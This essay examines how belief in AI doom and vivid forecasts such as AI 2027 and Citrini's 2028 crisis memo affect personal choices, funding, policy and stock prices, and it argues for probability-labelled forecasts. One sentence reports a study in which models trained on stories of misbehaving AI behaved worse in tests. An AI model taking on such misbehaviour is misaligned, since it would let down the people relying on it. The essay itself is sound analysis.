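The evidence on belief in AI doom is mostly anecdotal, and some of the anecdotes fit the argument badly. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes how the family of Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, was not saving for his two children's college education, because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans. That is a belief about what education will be worth rather than about doom, and everyone Marketplace interviewed who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

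Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told *Forbes* about a fear of dying before graduation because of AGI. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, Blair left, took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, and has no plans to return. Leaving university to work on a danger is partly like paying for safety testing. It can be reasonable even when the probability of the danger is far too low to justify emptying a pension, so Blair's decision is a less clear case of the second premise than it appears. Whether it was a good choice depends on how much the work helps and how hard it would be to go back.

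Some people in the AI safety community still consider the chance that they are wrong about AGI. On a forum popular with that community, Yanni asked how expecting a world after AGI had changed people's lives. One of the most cautious answers came from someone who had dropped everything in 2021 and crossed the Pacific to join Anthropic. This commenter advised against almost all the changes on Yanni's list that required a sacrifice, since a person who was wrong only about the timing "could have a remarkably bad time", but had no objection to spending more time with family and friends. The commenter also recalled that many researchers at RAND had declined to save for retirement during the Cold War, but gave no source. In the comments on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one person was unsure whether money would be worth anything in the future, but didn't consider that a decisive reason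 to spend it now.

Reports of distress also come mostly from personal accounts. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a young doctor in India recalls that timelines did not seem "so distressingly short" at the start of medical school. A climate researcher told Kokotajlo that scenarios like *AI 2027* could harm people's mental health and should go through something closer to peer review. Kokotajlo sympathised, but said his priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly. He hoped the scenario's slowdown ending had helped.

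Even an accurate warning would cause some distress, and that distress is still a harm. But a writer can avoid distress caused by a misunderstanding, such as a reader's belief that the authors were sure of the 2027 date.

### Funding, policy and credibility

An institution that treats a speculative scenario as established can affect many more people than an individual who does the same. One forum writer reports talking to more than five people connected to funders in or near the AI safety community about human intelligence enhancement, a slow project that might help people cope with advanced AI. All of them replied that it didn't matter because timelines were short. This is one person's account, and the writer presumably hoped for a better answer, so it doesn't show how common such replies are.

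Short timelines are a good reason to value slow projects less, but they seldom reduce the value to nothing. Suppose a fifteen-year project would do 100 units of good if it finished before AGI arrived, and a two-year project would almost certainly do 30. A funder who puts the chance of AGI within fifteen years at 60 percent should value the slow project at 40 and prefer it. The fast project is the better choice only if that chance is above 70 percent. A funder who says only that "timelines are short" could be above or below that threshold. If all funders defer to the same few forecasters, they may also all reject the same projects, leaving nobody prepared for a later arrival. Slow projects would be most useful if governments managed to delay AGI, which many of these funders want.

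Governments can make the same mistake by designing a policy around one imagined scenario. In the invented example below, a government can afford one of three plans, and the figures are units of benefit.

| Plan | If AI takes off quickly | If it develops slowly | Average at a 20% chance of fast takeoff | At 35% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency powers for a fast takeoff | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
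| Ordinary product regulation | 0 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Testing and incident reporting | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

An official who is 95 percent sure of a fast takeoff chooses emergency powers, which are the worst option if the evidence supports a probability of only 20 or 35 percent. Testing and incident reporting are close to the best option at either of those lower probabilities, but they are much worse than emergency powers if a fast takeoff is almost certain.

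A forecaster may also lose credibility when the predicted date passes without the event, and how much depends heavily on what listeners think the forecast was. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or merely good at getting attention, and that what attention-seekers predict fails to happen by the year they name nine times in ten. If the forecaster gave a 24 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and it doesn't arrive by then, the official's trust should fall only from 50 to 46 percent. If the official remembers the forecaster as 95 percent sure, that trust should fall to 5 percent.

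AI safety advocates had a similar worry in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, they feared that Washington would overreact to short-term disappointments and that new laws, including California's AI safety act, would be in danger. They also said their case had never depended on AGI being imminent. The basic argument for doom indeed contains no date, but it would be unsurprising if the public judged people by a date they had used to attract attention.

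### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. It describes an economic collapse, not a loss of human control, so believing it doesn't amount to believing in AI doom. But it shows the effect a vivid scenario can have when its readers have money at stake.

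In the story, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Software companies default too, because their customers can now build their own programs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38 percent. The story's preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

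Share prices fell the next day. The figures below come from Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles*, a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, and Choe's (2026) Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Possible causes besides the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 1% | President Trump's new 15% tariffs |
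| DoorDash, American Express | Over 6.5% | General fear of AI competition |
| KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% | Lenders to software companies were already falling |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa | At least 4% | General fear of AI competition |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's claim that its AI can modernise COBOL, an old language run mainly on IBM computers |

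Choe attributed the stock market's fall after the scenario first to tariffs and then to fear of AI rivals, and did not mention Citrini. The market had already been nervous for weeks. Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on 12 February, ten days before the scenario was published. That was a bigger drop than the one after the scenario. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reports that American software shares had fallen 24 percent since the start of the year, and that Matt Shumer's essay had also been circulating among investors.

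The scenario probably caused some of Monday's losses. Tariffs and a tool for old IBM programs can't easily explain why shares in a food delivery company and a credit card company, both named in the memo, fell more than six times as much as the index. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". To measure how much the scenario contributed, an economist would have to compare the companies named in the memo with similar companies that it left out. IBM's fall, the most dramatic of the day, has the clearest rival explanation.

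Investors could sell without treating the scenario as established. If a company would lose 60 percent of its value in such a crisis, a 6 percent fall in its share price implies that investors raised their estimate of the chance of the crisis by only 10 percentage points. A summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), an interview with Citrini's founder, gives the scenario a probability of 10–15 percent. One fund manager told Reuters, "I would take it seriously, not literally." Some investors may have sold because they expected others to.

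The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. Advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before, which counts against the memo's claim that layoffs had already begun. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power, and if that pushed its price above the cost of human labour, companies would keep their workers. Higher productivity also lowers prices, and the owners of profits spend or reinvest them. But Lichtenberg also describes a precedent for part of the story, the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

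The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of academic finance experts on a related question, whether a productivity boom driven by AI would substantially reduce the value of companies with many office workers. With responses weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. The economist Anil Kashyap objected that large organisations in the scenario react far faster than real ones do.

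Parts of the scenario looked less fanciful by the summer. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned that a sharp fall in AI-related prices could set off a wider credit crunch. In July, according to Fortune, a profit warning from IBM "appeared to confirm" that AI was displacing traditional software, until then a mostly theoretical fear among investors. Neither event makes 10 percent unemployment in 2028 likely, but an investor who dismissed the memo as fiction in February would have missed a useful description of two real weaknesses.

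### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a false rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, no bank can repay everyone at once, and the rumour comes true. Afterwards the people who spread it appear to have been right. Merton also noted the reverse case, a prophecy that changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

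The Citrini scenario could in principle have worked like the rumour. If it had frightened investors into pulling their money out of funds that lend to software companies, those companies would have found it harder to borrow and more of them would have defaulted. The Bank for International Settlements found some lending funds selling assets to repay nervous investors, but that doesn't show that the scenario made them nervous.

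A story that presents a race as inevitable could speed up that race. Suppose each of two countries would rather go slowly, but will race if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Both put the chance at 40 percent and go slowly. Then officials in both capitals read the same persuasive story in which both countries race, and raise their estimates to 60 percent. Both now race, although neither country's preferences have changed.

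*AI 2027* could fuel competition between the United States and China even though its authors wrote that they were not recommending anything, since a reader can act on a prediction without taking it as advice. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, claims that doomsday talk fuels competition between nations, but there is little evidence that it does. If the two countries were already racing, a warning might even slow them by showing each that the winner could lose control of the AI it had built.

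Warnings about AI may also affect how AI behaves, because language models learn from text that includes stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues found that models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved worse in tests, while those trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI behaved better.

A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm. Suppose one theory gives a 60 percent chance of disaster without a slowdown and 15 percent with one, while a sceptic's theory gives 1 percent either way. Someone who initially considers the theories equally likely then sees that no disaster has happened. Their probability for the first theory should fall from 50 to 29 percent if there was no slowdown, but only to 46 percent if there was one, because both theories predicted that things would probably turn out well with a slowdown. Forecasters can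 allow for this in advance by giving a separate probability for each policy, as Kokotajlo did for his own plan.

### Dismissing a scenario too easily

An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares AI warnings with older stories of apocalypse and describes them as "of less concern in the making of policy" than as a sign of repressed ancient anxieties. Dismissing the warnings this way is the opposite mistake from treating a speculative scenario as established. An official who followed the essay's advice would never find out whether engineers can control AI.

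Price's example of a fatal dismissal is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. A NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

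NASA's managers told the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. Its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely, but the chance of that was 79 percent even if the engineers were right. Similarly, years without an AI disaster are only modest evidence against a risk that is small each year, and even weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built.

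Price thinks the *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" made an error like NASA's before the *Challenger* disaster. The editors wanted attention for AI's present harms, though Hoes and Gilardi later found that warnings of extinction don't consistently reduce concern about those harms. Price argues that wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one, so people need much better evidence to set the subject aside than to look into it. He doesn't claim that the people giving the warnings are right, and he grants that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has that sort of expertise in AGI.

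Price's rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to ignore the risk, but people who propose drastic remedies also bear a burden of proof, which he doesn't dwell on. A badly designed pause could let a more reckless developer take the lead, which could also be catastrophic.

A missed date is an equally poor reason to stop paying attention to forecasts. A reader who lost interest in January 2026, when newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed AI doom, would have missed that his group had returned to earlier dates by November. Some preparations also have to begin before anyone is certain. If governments start developing ways to verify a US–Chinese pause only once everyone agrees that superintelligence is a year away, they will probably be too late.

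### Guarding against both errors

Printing a range of dates as prominently as a scenario's title makes it harder for frightened readers to treat the scenario as settled, and for sceptics to declare it refuted when one of those years passes without the predicted events. The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks for 2024*, which includes inadequately controlled AI, gives each risk a probability and warns that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong.

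Several scenarios are better than one, provided that each is labelled with how likely its authors think it is. The bank Citi publishes a list of "wild cards", events that it considers improbable but very damaging. Citi's *Wild Cards* (2026) reports that one of them, a conflict with Iran that disrupted the flow of oil, happened shortly after the list came out. Because the conflict was labelled improbable, clients had reason not to plan their whole business around it, but its place on the list gave them a reason to check whether they could survive it. One hit doesn't show that Citi's probabilities are accurate, because testing them would require counting how many wild cards came true out of a large number.

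A forecast should state its conditions next to the probability. A legislator who reads "Ten percent if companies carry on as they are, 3 percent with compulsory testing" can see what testing might achieve, which a single figure of 6 percent would not show.

Forecasters and institutions can also set a date for review, as Valentine did in proposing 2028, and write down beforehand which results would change their plans. A funder might review slow projects every January and fund more of them if its own median forecast for AGI has moved two years later. A student worried about AI can similarly ask for a year's leave instead of dropping out, and decide before the year starts what would justify not returning.
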